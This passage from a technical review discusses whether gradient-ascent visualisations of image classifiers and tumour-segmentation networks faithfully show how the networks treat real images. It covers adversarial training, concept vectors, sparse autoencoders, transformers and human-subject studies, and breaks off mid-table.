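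AT-50 is the better case, since it keeps about half of its mIoU under attack while Pre keeps almost none. Even that figure may be too high, because *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) reports that earlier attacks severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation networks.

### Filling holes and painting from a mask

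For the main test, Sandoval-Segura had each network fill a blanked-out square in each of seven photographs. The networks used Santurkar and colleagues' hole-filling objective, given earlier. Pre filled the squares with high-frequency patterns. AT-50 and AT-101 produced plausible colours and shapes in most cases. On a photograph of an airliner, AT-50 added a rudder and continued the body of the plane, while AT-101 added what look like windows in a white fuselage. RB did better than Pre but could not fill the squares convincingly.

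Some of the shape in these fillings comes from the mask, which gives the true label of every missing pixel. In the airliner photograph, the mask outlines the tail, so a rudder in the right place is weak evidence that the network has learned where rudders go. But the mask contains no colours or windows, and Pre produced noise with the same mask.

A second set of holes was harder to fill. On a hand-picked photograph of a car, AT-50 produced a good right headlight but not a plausible left one. AT-101 came closer to symmetry, but its shapes did not resemble headlights. Neither network could restore a cyclist's face, though both roughly matched the skin colour when filling in the legs and feet. Sandoval-Segura points out that the objective does not reward realistic details. The mask labels a face only as "person", so any texture that raises the person score satisfies the objective.

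The last test gave the networks only a mask with cars and a person in it. AT-50 produced repeated car parts, including windows and wheels, and put legs and part of an arm in the person region. AT-101's image was more abstract, with many shapes like tail lights and a few human faces. Pre again produced fine patterns, although they clustered faintly where the person should be.

### How strong is the segmentation evidence?

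The contrast between Pre and the two adversarially trained networks is visible without measurement and is in the direction expected from the classifier results. But the study shows only a handful of images, and the author judged them by eye while knowing which network made each one. Pre had also finished its training, while limited computing power cut the training of AT-50 and AT-101 short, so the attack is not the only difference between the networks. A network trained without the attack and stopped after nine epochs would have been a useful control.

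A second network or human raters could judge whether the images are recognisable, instead of the author. *Inverting and Understanding Object Detectors* (2021) checks whether a second detector recognises the objects in an image made from the first. The same check would be easy to run with segmentation networks, but the high Inception Scores of Santurkar and colleagues suggest that such images can score well on other networks without closely resembling photographs. Human raters would avoid this problem. In *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (2020), six radiologists rated attribution maps from classifiers of X-ray, CT and MRI scans, and found those from adversarially trained classifiers significantly easier to interpret.

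AT-101 gives the oddest result, because it barely segments anything yet fills holes plausibly. Even if the background logit is 3 and the aeroplane logit is 1 all over a plane, so that every label there is wrong, following the gradient of the aeroplane logit can still add windows and wings. Santurkar and colleagues likewise generated their ImageNet pictures with a classifier that was only 45% accurate. A recognisable synthetic input is therefore not evidence that the network labels real images well.

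Sandoval-Segura expected segmentation networks to do better than classifiers, but the images were less realistic than those of Santurkar and colleagues. The paper argues that a label for every pixel should teach a network the local features of objects, which should help it fill holes. It also argues that a single label for the whole image may teach a classifier the global features of objects, which could make its gradients less noisy. The results favour the second argument, but only if the short training does not explain the less realistic images.

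The type of attack is another possible cause. AT-50 and AT-101 were trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, whereas *Mind the Detail* (2025), a study of MRI reconstruction, uses $\ell_2$ attacks because they generally give a network better generative abilities. When Santurkar and colleagues trained horse-and-zebra classifiers against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the classifiers appeared to rely on the background instead of the animals. Comparing a classifier and a segmentation network with the same backbone, photographs, attack and training time would separate these explanations, but no later study seems to have done this.

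### Do recognisable gradients imply robustness?

If they did, a clear synthetic input from a tumour network would also be evidence that the network resists attack. The first results against this came from classifiers of small photographs. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, varied how far the attacker could change each pixel during training, then measured accuracy (in percent) under a stronger ten-step attack:

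| Limit in training | No attack | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 90.88 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 90.95 | 34.33 | 4.53 |
| 2/255 | 90.88 | 50.76 | 14.41 |
| 4/255 | 89.79 | 61.28 | 27.30 |
| 8/255 | 87.25 | 73.99 | 47.37 |

Even the classifier trained against changes of 1/255 had gradients that matched the objects in the images, though an attack of 8/255 fooled it almost every time. It had some robustness, since it classified 34% of images correctly under the weaker attack, while the ordinary classifier got almost none right. The experiment shows that recognisable gradients need only a little robustness, but not that they can appear without any.

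Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, approached the question from the other side. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images, by adding a second term to the usual error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(x,y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \left[1 - \cos\left(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x,c)\right)\right].$$

Here $f_c$ is the classifier's output for class $c$, and $g(x,c)$ is a direction that should make the image look more like that class. The simplest choice of $g$ points from the image to the average training image of the class. The best choice came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. With it, a ResNet-18 classified 55.4% of test images correctly under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.5, compared with 0% after ordinary training and 60.8% after adversarial training against such attacks. Accuracy on clean images fell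 from 93.6% to 78.6%. Raising $\lambda$ made the gradients more recognisable and the classifier more robust.

This shows that teaching a classifier aligned gradients can make it robust, but a classifier can also have aligned gradients without being robust. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. The defence takes noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines the predictions that several layers make from them. Following its gradients from a blank image produces cat-like features, which its inventors took as one sign of robustness. Under a standard set of attacks, the classifier kept 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs. Zhang and colleagues then attacked a version without the step that combines the layers' predictions, averaging over the random noise. The images from this attack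 reduced the full defence's accuracy to 11%.

A network can have meaningful gradients but little robustness, because the direction of a gradient does not show how little the image must change to get a different label. Suppose a network labels a region as tumour when its mean brightness is below 0.50, and lesions have a mean brightness of 0.49 and healthy liver 0.51. The gradient points along brightness, which a radiologist would find meaningful, but an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.03 can flip every label.

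Srinivas and colleagues give the best account of what the gradients of robust classifiers have in common. They treat natural images as lying on a smooth surface, or manifold, that occupies a small part of the space of all possible images. They prove that, for very small random changes, a classifier is insensitive to changes off this surface exactly when its gradient lies along the surface. For example, if the output is $f = 3a + 4b$, where $a$ moves along the surface and $b$ moves off it, then 16/25, or 64%, of the squared gradient points off the surface, and $b$ accounts for the same share of the output's response to random noise. If training reduces the weight of $b$ to 1, both shares fall to 10%.

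Robust training should reduce the weight of $b$ first, because ignoring everything off the surface does not reduce accuracy. Real images of different classes differ along the surface, so becoming insensitive to those differences does reduce it. Too much robustness should therefore be harmful, and experiments support this. As training for robustness became stronger, classifiers' gradients became more like those of a diffusion model up to an intermediate level, then became less recognisable as accuracy fell. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) shows a similar pattern in medical classifiers. Gradients followed the lesion more closely as the $\ell_2$ limit rose from 0.5 to 4, but noise began to return at 9.

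More robust networks therefore tend strongly to have more recognisable gradients, up to a limit. In the face classifiers of *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for example, greater robustness generally came with gradients that traced the eyes, nose and mouth more clearly. Inferring robustness from a recognisable image is unsafe, particularly when a regulariser or a special search has helped to make the image readable.

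The search method can make synthetic images recognisable even without adversarial training. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They wrote an image as a sum of layers with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels and optimised all the layers together, with random shifts and noise. This produced recognisable volcanoes and street scenes from ordinary CLIP models, which small attacks easily fool. But when *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) sampled images that CLIP matches to descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom", they all looked like noise. CLIP matches both kinds of image to text, so the recognisable ones show only part of what it responds to.

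### Shared features without shared categories

Recognisable images might still suggest that a robust network sorts images into classes as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on four robust ImageNet classifiers. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently labelled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels.

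Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures made to target it. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two classifiers targeted by a picture agrees with any given answer. One classifier could still have done much better than the others, but none did. A more informative comparison used 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with a participant 67% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust of these classifiers agreed with participants no more often than the others did.

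A wheel in one of AT-50's synthetic cars therefore suggests that wheels raise the network's car score, much as they make a person more likely to see a car, but it is not evidence that the network distinguishes cars from buses as a person would.

### Using adversarial training to inspect a network

Someone who wants to understand a tumour network already in use can't simply replace it with an adversarially trained one, because the images would describe the replacement. The replacement may also segment much less accurately. AT-50 had about half the clean mIoU of Pre, although its short training probably accounts for some of the gap.

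Weak adversarial training reduces the problem, at least in classifiers. In Aggarwal and colleagues' table, training against changes of 1/255 did not reduce clean accuracy and was enough to make the gradients recognisable. *MAGIC* (2022) uses a "quasi-robust" classifier for the same reason when generating images from masks.

*Mind the Detail* goes a step further and keeps the robust network close to the original. It fine-tunes the backbone of an object detector so that its features for an attacked image match those that the original backbone gives for the clean image:

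$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \le r} \left\lVert g_\phi(x_i+\delta) - g_{\text{orig}}(x_i)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Making a robust copy of a network needs no labels, and a large collection of everyday photographs worked better for it than the MRI scans. The same procedure could give a segmentation network a robust copy with similar features and more readable gradients. Comparing the two networks' outlines on real scans would show whether the copy is close enough to stand in for the original.

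## Can the target be a concept instead of a neuron or a class?

So far, the user has targeted a class, a pixel's logit or an internal channel, all of which the network already has. A radiologist might want to study calcification inside a tumour, for which the network may have no output or dedicated channel. To make a synthetic input for such a concept, the user first has to find a direction in the network's internal activations that represents it.

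### Why one neuron may be a poor target

The CaffeNet unit that responds to both human and lion faces combines two similar things, but a better-known neuron in another image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a pattern across several neurons, with the patterns overlapping.

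A concept target is a weighted sum of neuron responses, and the list of weights is its direction. Suppose two neurons respond with 0.8 and 0.6 to a lesion, and with 0.8 and −0.6 to a blood vessel. Ascent on the first neuron could produce either, since both give 0.8. The weighted sum 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second gives 0.96 for the lesion and 0 for the vessel, so ascent on that sum would favour the lesion.

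Some researchers dispute that neurons mix concepts so badly. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata studied image and language models and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image classifier InceptionV1. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

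The second result is less reassuring for activation maximisation than it sounds, because it concerns what a neuron adds to the output, while activation maximisation shows the inputs that trigger the neuron. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, so it has a simple effect on the output but responds to unrelated inputs.

Evidence from other work on language models is mixed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as the learned features described below. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, found that larger models need more neurons for each token, but a smaller share of their total. Even if most neurons turn out to be clean, there is no guarantee that any of them matches the concept a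 radiologist has in mind.

### A direction fitted to examples

A concept activation vector is a direction that separates images containing a concept from images without it. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018. The user makes and visualises one as follows:

1. Collect images with the concept and images without it.
2. Run them all through the network and record the activations $z$ at one layer.
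3. Fit a linear classifier, called a probe, so that $v \cdot z + b$ is positive for images with the concept and negative for the rest.
4. Scale the weights $v$ to length one. This is the concept vector.
5. Start from a random image and use gradient ascent to bring its activations into line with $v$.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, use the objective

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \frac{f_l(x)\cdot v}{\lVert f_l(x)\rVert},$$

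where $f_l(x)$ is the activation at layer $l$. The division keeps the ascent from winning by making every activation larger. If $v = (1, 0)$, activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) have dot products of 3 and 6, but both score 0.6. Only a change in the proportions raises the score.

The network in this study is a ResNet50 that classifies ImageNet photographs, not a segmentation network. The researchers fitted a vector for each of 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, usually using 50 photographs that contained the object and 50 that did not. With so few photographs and so many activations, the probe could separate the training images perfectly for every concept without having to rely on the object itself.

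To test how much the probes relied on context, the researchers trained a probe for "horse" and collected photographs without horses that it wrongly labelled as horses. They then trained a second probe to recognise these photographs. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way detected the object with 74% accuracy, although their training images never contained it. Ordinary probes reached 81%, and chance is 50%. The two kinds of probe also had similar vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a similarity of 0.44.

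A probe's accuracy is poor evidence that gradient ascent on its vector will show the concept. For example, the synthetic input for "car" contained vegetation and road. Both became much fainter when the researchers removed the component that the car vector shared with a vector trained on mistaken cars.

### Masks instead of image labels

A mask tells the probe where the object is. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues shrank each mask to the size of the layer's grid and computed a score at every cell,

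$$\phi_{uv} = \sum_k v_{k,uv}\, z_{k,uv},$$

where $k$ runs over the channels. They then fitted $v$ so that $\phi$ was high inside the mask and low outside it, using cross-entropy at each cell. The probe works like a tiny segmentation network on top of the classifier, which itself never learned from masks.

A photograph with only two cells, a car above a road, shows the difference between fitting a label and fitting a mask. One channel outputs 1 on metal and another outputs 1 on road. Weights of (1, 1) give the photograph a total of 2 and a blank one 0, so they separate the two by label. They don't fit the mask, because the road cell scores 1 when it should score low. Weights of (1, −1) fix this by giving the car 1 and the road −1.

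As expected, the synthetic images made with vectors fitted to masks showed boats with less water, cars with less road, and horses with less grass or hay. The researchers judged this by eye, but both sets came from the same ascent with the same random rotations, scaling and cropping, so the regulariser can't explain the difference.

They also measured the vectors on real photographs. In the table, "random backgrounds" means they replaced everything around the object. The last column is the share of positive evidence inside the object's mask. The last two rows use a single weight per channel instead of a separate weight at every position.

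| Vector fitted to | Accuracy | Accuracy, random backgrounds | Evidence inside the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 83% | 55% | 16% |
| Masks | 63% | 59% | 23% |
| Image labels, one weight per channel | 85% | 57% | 19% |
| Masks, one weight per channel | 73% | 61% | 23% |

Masks made the vectors less dependent on background, but only modestly. The last column favours the mask vectors because it measures nearly what they were fitted to do. On random backgrounds, which are a fairer test, their advantage is about four percentage points. They are worse at detecting objects in ordinary photographs, possibly because of the cancellation in the toy example, where weights of (1, −1) give the car and road a total of 0, the same as a blank photograph.

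Less background does not always mean a better picture of the concept. The mask vector for "car" responded more to shiny metal, which covers the whole object, and the label vector more to wheels, which are more distinctive. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues caution that none of their probes fully matched its concept. Some vectors, including those for "building", also relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps to detect sky. Heat maps revealed this, but synthetic images did not readily show it.

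A concept vector can also stand for something the network represents but does not use. To check, the user can move a real image's activations slightly along $v$ and see whether the output changes. In the ResNet50, moving along the "dog" direction raised the probabilities of dog breeds about 70% of the time and those of most other classes near 50% of the time.

Segmentation datasets already contain masks, which would make this approach convenient for tumour networks. But the most useful concepts are those the network has no class for, such as calcification, and someone would have to outline these separately. The choice of layer would also matter, because in a U-Net a concept vector at the coarsest grid would miss any fine detail that reaches the output only through the skip connections.

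### A direction learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without being told what to look for. It is a small second network that takes the activations $z$ at one position, rewrites them as a longer list of features $h$, and tries to reconstruct $z$ from that list. A penalty keeps most features at zero, so each position needs only a few:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - (W h + b)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}(q_k), \qquad h_k = [q_k > 0]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(m_k).$$

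Here $q_k$ determines whether feature $k$ is on, and $m_k$ sets its strength. Both are weighted sums of the activations. Each column of $W$ is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction. With a concept vector, the user names the concept first and may see it in the image because they expect to. An autoencoder feature has no name, so the user has to work out what it means.

*Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) uses dictionary learning, which includes sparse autoencoders, as a general framework for automatic concept extraction. Fel used MACO to visualise the concepts extracted from an ImageNet classifier.

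Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, applied the method to microscope images of nerve cells grown from the cells of healthy people and Parkinson's patients. They trained a convolutional classifier on over 100,000 images to separate healthy cells from three groups with disease mutations. A linear classifier on its activations was 90.3% accurate. The autoencoder turned the 512 channels at each position into 4,096 features, about three of which were active at a time.

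To visualise a feature, they maximised its average response over the grid:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} h_k(x)_{uv} - \lambda_2 \lVert \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 - \lambda_1 \lVert x \rVert_1 \right).$$

The ascent adjusted the wave coefficients $\hat{x}$ rather than the pixels, with both penalty weights at $10^{-4}$. It also applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale. The on-off switch in $h_k$ has a slope of zero and would give the ascent no gradient, so the researchers replaced it with a smooth curve. A synthetic input could therefore score well while the real switch stays partly off. Running the finished image through the original autoencoder would show whether this had happened.

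Park and colleagues report that the images matched recognisable structures, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus. They support this with example images, not a score. Readers can learn little about the feature from the dark backgrounds, because the researchers included the penalty on $\lVert x \rVert_1$ to produce them. Averaging over the grid also favours repeated patterns, as it does for an ordinary channel.

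A larger concern is that the autoencoder's reconstruction missed 72% of the variance in the activations at the strong penalty the researchers chose for interpretation. With a penalty one-sixteenth as large, it missed 24%, but about 13 features were on at a time. The features still supported a classification accuracy of 88.2%, so they kept most of the information that separates the four groups. The missing variance could matter more for a segmentation network, which also needs exact boundaries. Inserting the reconstruction into the network and measuring the drop in Dice would show how much it matters.

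The researchers chose a convolutional network partly because its activations are easy to trace to places in the image. They caution that other architectures, including vision transformers, and other clinical fields need separate tests.

### Transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. Its layers exchange information among all the tokens. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one position in that list as a channel and combined its values over all tokens to get an equivalent of the channel objective. The images from their ViT-B/16 classifier were more abstract and diffuse than those from their three convolutional classifiers, and lacked clear boundaries. They attribute this to the exchange of information across the whole image.

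That exchange also affects segmentation objectives. In a standard transformer, ascent on one pixel's logit can change the whole image, not just a limited receptive field, so a structure far from the target pixel may appear because it influences that pixel's label.

Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, tested how well pathologists could recognise images made from a transformer. They froze the weights of UNI, a large transformer for tissue images, and trained a linear layer on top to classify small patches of tissue. For each of nine tissue types from colorectal cancer slides, they maximised the class logit for 8,192 steps.

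The target class was also a direction of the kind described above. The transformer was frozen, and each logit was a weighted sum of its final outputs, with weights fitted to image labels. The warning about background therefore applies here too, because a tissue type's logit may include whatever tends to accompany that tissue in the slides.

Four pathologists labelled real and synthetic patches. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.75 on real patches and 0.31 on synthetic ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. If they had used all nine labels equally often, this would mean that two of them agreed on 78% of the real patches and 39% of the synthetic ones. Fat, lymphocytes, normal mucosa and tumour remained fairly recognisable. Connective tissue and smooth muscle, which also look alike in real slides, were harder to tell apart.

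A second kind of target did better. Gustav and colleagues grouped real patches by their activations at a middle layer, averaged the activations in each group to get a target $f^*$, and searched for an image that matched it by minimising $\lVert f_l(x) - f^* \rVert_2^2$. Kappa was 0.58 for the nine tissue types. The numbers are not strictly comparable because the two sets of synthetic images differ in more than the objective. However, a target averaged from real activations does stop the search from pushing the response beyond anything real tissue produces. Agreement depended heavily on the categories. Kappa was 0.82 for five cancer types with colon and rectal adenocarcinoma merged, and 0.11 for eleven types kept separate.

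The researchers treat the images as exploratory summaries that depend on the model, the layer and the data, not as causal explanations of the model's decisions. They add that agreement between pathologists does not validate the model. They made the images from one trained model per dataset and leave tests with other starting images and settings to future work.

### Three-dimensional and promptable models

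The transformers in both studies classify whole images, and the concept vectors and autoencoder features came from convolutional classifiers. These results show that the targets work on two-dimensional classifiers, but they do not show how the targets behave in a segmentation transformer or on a full scan. The brain-tumour study used segmentation networks, but only on single slices.

In principle, a concept vector works unchanged in three dimensions, since it can assign one weight to each channel regardless of the number of positions. The synthetic input is harder to optimise and to interpret. A cube 128 voxels wide has 128 times as many values as a slice of the same width, and a reader who sees only selected slices may miss a structure or mistake part of a tube for a round lesion. Shifts, rotations and any natural spectrum would also have to be three-dimensional, or the image could look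 smooth within each slice but noisy between slices.

Promptable models need a different target. Segment Anything, which Meta released in 2023, takes an image and a prompt, such as a click or a box, and outlines the object at that place without naming its class, so it has no tumour logit to maximise. Gradient ascent on the mask's logits around a click would instead search for an input that makes the model outline an object there, and any shape with a clear border might be enough.

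A concept vector could provide a named target for Segment Anything, whose masks have no class labels. The model processes the image before combining the result with the prompt, so a user could fit a "tumour" direction to the image features and visualise it without choosing a click. Whether the model uses that direction to draw an outline would still depend on the prompt. The user could test this on real scans by moving the image features along the vector and checking whether the outline changes for each of several clicks on the same lesion.

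## Do the synthetic images show how the network treats real images?

Gradient ascent on any target described so far, from a single pixel to a concept vector, produces an image that did not come from a camera or scanner. Training does not ensure that this image shows how the network treats real ones, because it rewards correct labels on real scans and barely constrains the network's behaviour on other images.

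### Same outlines, different synthetic inputs

Two networks can draw identical outlines on every real scan and still produce different synthetic inputs. Let the tumour logit of one network be $f(x)$ and that of the other be

$$f'(x) = f(x) + 10\,s(x),$$

where $s(x)$ measures the strength of stripes exactly one pixel wide. If real scans never contain such stripes, $s$ is zero on all of them and the two networks have the same Dice score. Ascent on $f$ might produce a round, dark patch, while ascent on $f'$ fills the image with stripes. The second network really does respond to stripes, but this has no bearing on how it outlines tumours.

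The reverse can happen too. Let $a$ be the brightness of a lesion and $b$ the brightness of its surroundings, both between 0 and 1, and compare

$$f = 0.99a - 0.01b + 0.01, \qquad g = 0.01a - 0.99b + 0.99.$$

Both $f$ and $g$ reach their maximum of 1 for a bright lesion on a dark background and their minimum of 0 for a dark lesion on a bright background. Gradient ascent that reaches the maximum therefore produces the same image for both. But $f$ depends almost entirely on the lesion and $g$ on the surroundings, so on a scan that is bright everywhere, $f$ is 0.99 and $g$ is 0.01.

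One assumption that would close the gap is a known limit $L$ on how fast the response can change:

$$|f(x) - f(x^*)| \le L\,\lVert x - x^* \rVert.$$

Suppose the synthetic input $x^*$ has a logit of 10 and a real scan is at distance 5 from it. If the limit $L$ is 0.5, the scan's logit must be at least 7.5. If $L$ is 20, the logit could be anything from −90 to 110. The assumption therefore helps only if the synthetic input is close to real scans and $L$ is small and known.

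People who interpret these images usually rely on a looser assumption, that the network processes a synthetic input through the same internal features as a real image. Researchers can test this assumption directly, unlike the assumption that $L$ is small.

### What the maximum leaves open

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, prove how little the location of a maximum guarantees. Their argument runs as follows:

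1. A response $f$ gives every image a number between 0 and 1.
2. A perfect visualisation gives the user the image with the highest response, the image with the lowest, and both values.
3. The user applies some rule, of any kind, to predict the response to a new image.
4. A rule that ignores the pictures and always guesses halfway between the two values is never wrong by more than half the range.
5. For any other rule and any network, there is a second network with the same visualisation for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

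No rule for reading the pictures therefore comes with a better guarantee than the rule that ignores them.

For example, suppose an image has one pixel, and two responses to it are both 0 when the pixel is black and 1 when it is white. As the pixel brightens, the first response quickly rises almost to 1 and then levels off, while the second stays near 0 until the pixel is nearly white. At medium grey, the first is close to 1 and the second close to 0. Both are highest at white, so their visualisations are identical. Any rule that predicts responses from the visualisation alone therefore gives the same prediction for both at medium grey, and is wrong by at least about 0.5 for one of them.

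Both of these responses always rise with brightness, and both can consist of a few straight segments. Knowing either fact would not help the user. The theorem covers both cases, as well as neural networks in general and networks trained to minimise their average error. In all these cases, the user cannot even be sure whether a new image's response is closer to the highest value or the lowest. For convex functions, the unavoidable error falls only to a quarter of the range.

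A limit on the rate of change helps if it is tight enough. In the one-pixel example, a limit of 1 over the whole range of brightness forces the response to be a straight line, so the user can predict it exactly. With a limit of 1.5, the response at medium grey lies between 0.25 and 0.75. With a limit of 2, it can again take any value from 0 to 1.

This worst-case result rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that most interpretations are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often ordinary training produces misleading cases, though they point out that very simple functions can create them.

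The theorem also concerns only the end of the ascent, and earlier steps can reveal more. In the lesion example, the first step on $f$ changes the lesion 99 times as much as the surroundings, while the first step on $g$ changes the surroundings 99 times as much as the lesion. This is a reason to record curves during the ascent, as the liver study did.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a classifier can alter it so that its synthetic inputs are misleading but its behaviour on photographs barely changes. An outside auditor should therefore not rely on the synthetic images alone.

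### Different routes through a classifier

Geirhos and colleagues compared how photographs and synthetic inputs pass through an unaltered Inception-V1 (another name for GoogLeNet). At each layer they measured the rank correlation between the activations of two photographs of the same class, between those of two photographs of different classes, and between those of a photograph and a synthetic input of the same class. They then rescaled the results so that 1 meant "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 meant "as similar as two photographs of different classes". For example, correlations of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22 at one layer would give the synthetic input a score of 0.2.

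In roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the synthetic inputs scored close to 0, meaning that the activations for a synthetic cat were about as similar to those for a photograph of an aeroplane as to those for a photograph of a cat. Similarity rose only in the last third. The comparison used ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthetic inputs for each.

Differences in the earliest layers might be harmless, since those layers respond to edges and textures that a synthetic input need not share with a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, but argue that the layers that respond to parts of objects should agree. They also tested whether any unfamiliar kind of image would produce such large differences, using new photographs of the same classes and photographs of objects outside the classifier's 1,000 classes. Except in the last few layers, the network still processed two of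 these photographs of the same kind of object more similarly than it processed a photograph and a synthetic input.

Part of the mismatch may come from layout. The correlation compares activations position by position, so a synthetic input with the right parts in the wrong places would score poorly. Objects in ImageNet photographs tend to be near the centre, whereas synthetic inputs often have parts scattered over the whole image. Comparing each channel's average activation across all positions would show how much of the mismatch remains.

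Even so, the result is evidence against the assumption that the network processes both kinds of image along the same path, at least for this classifier and the 2017 visualisation method. A synthetic image that passes the check could still mislead a reader. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass because all the cows in the training photographs stand on it. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass the check, but a reader would probably conclude that the unit detects cows.

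Görgün and colleagues offer a partial comparison for VITAL, which fits synthetic images to the activations of real ones. They plotted activations from a late layer of a ResNet50 for five dog breeds. Images from the older Fourier method clustered at one point, away from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell in the middle of the photographs of the correct breeds. VITAL should do well on this test because it optimises for similar activations. The middle layers, where Inception-V1 showed the largest mismatch, would be a harder one.

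### Can people predict a classifier's response?

A synthetic image could teach people something useful even if the network processes it in an unusual way. Researchers have tested whether synthetic images are useful by showing them to people and asking them to predict how a classifier responds to photographs.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for one channel of GoogLeNet and asked which of two new photographs activated that channel strongly. The references were either synthetic images or the photographs with the most extreme activations. In the first experiment, the ten participants were correct 82% of the time with synthetic references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were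 also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, and answered almost four seconds faster.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, gave the same ranking. When people saw only one strongly activating reference, they got 65% right with a synthetic image and 73% with a photograph. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing channels that seemed especially easy to interpret made a significant difference.

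Photographs had an advantage in this task because the questions were also about photographs, so participants could look for a similar picture. The comparison is still fair for this purpose, because a faithful synthetic input should let people predict the response to real images.

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate a cause from what merely accompanies it, such as the bird from the branch. The previous task does not test this, but Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) did so in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different place. Participants were asked to choose the copy that activated the channel more. If synthetic images isolate the cause, they should help people see which square covers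 it.

The synthetic images helped, but no more than photographs or other references did. Participants got about 67% right with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs or other references, and 60% with no references. Each condition had 50 participants. Two simple strategies that use no references reached 63%. One was to pick the copy whose main object was less covered. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the other participants. Combining synthetic images with photographs gave no further improvement.

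These experiments used a single classifier from 2014. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first task on nine classifiers, with 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were more helpful than synthetic images throughout. Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those from an ordinary one, which supports the idea that adversarial training makes synthetic images more readable. Photographs were still far more helpful for the adversarially trained network.

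The same study also made the questions harder. In the easy version, the choice was between the most and least activating photographs in the whole dataset. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to chance, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. The theorem gives reason to expect this, since an image that maximises activation gives little information about ordinary responses.

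That limit matters more for segmentation because a network draws the edge of a tumour at pixels with middling scores, where the tumour and background logits are nearly equal. A synthetic input that pushes the tumour logit as high as possible could show a typical tumour without showing where the network would draw its edge.

### Better images, easier questions?

All these results concern older visualisation methods, and better images might help people more. Fel describes a covered-photograph test of MACO, a method that fixes the strength of each wave in the image. The test had 174 participants and compared four conditions, one without visualisations, on three classifiers. Both the visualisation method and the classifier significantly affected how often people chose correctly.

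Görgün and colleagues ran two studies of VITAL. In the first, 58 people rated how well images matched a word and how well they matched photographs that activate a neuron, and described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The median similarity between their descriptions and the true class was more than 0.2 higher for VITAL than for the other methods, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

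The ratings against photographs favour VITAL, which fits its images to such photographs. The free-description test is harder to pass by design, but it shows only that people recognise the class. Someone who correctly says "mushroom" still does not know whether the network relies on the cap or the stem.

The second study, with 42 people, is more relevant to faithfulness because it used the covered-photograph task. These are the shares of correct answers for a ResNet50:

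| Images from | Class outputs | Internal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 100% | 95.2% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | Not available |
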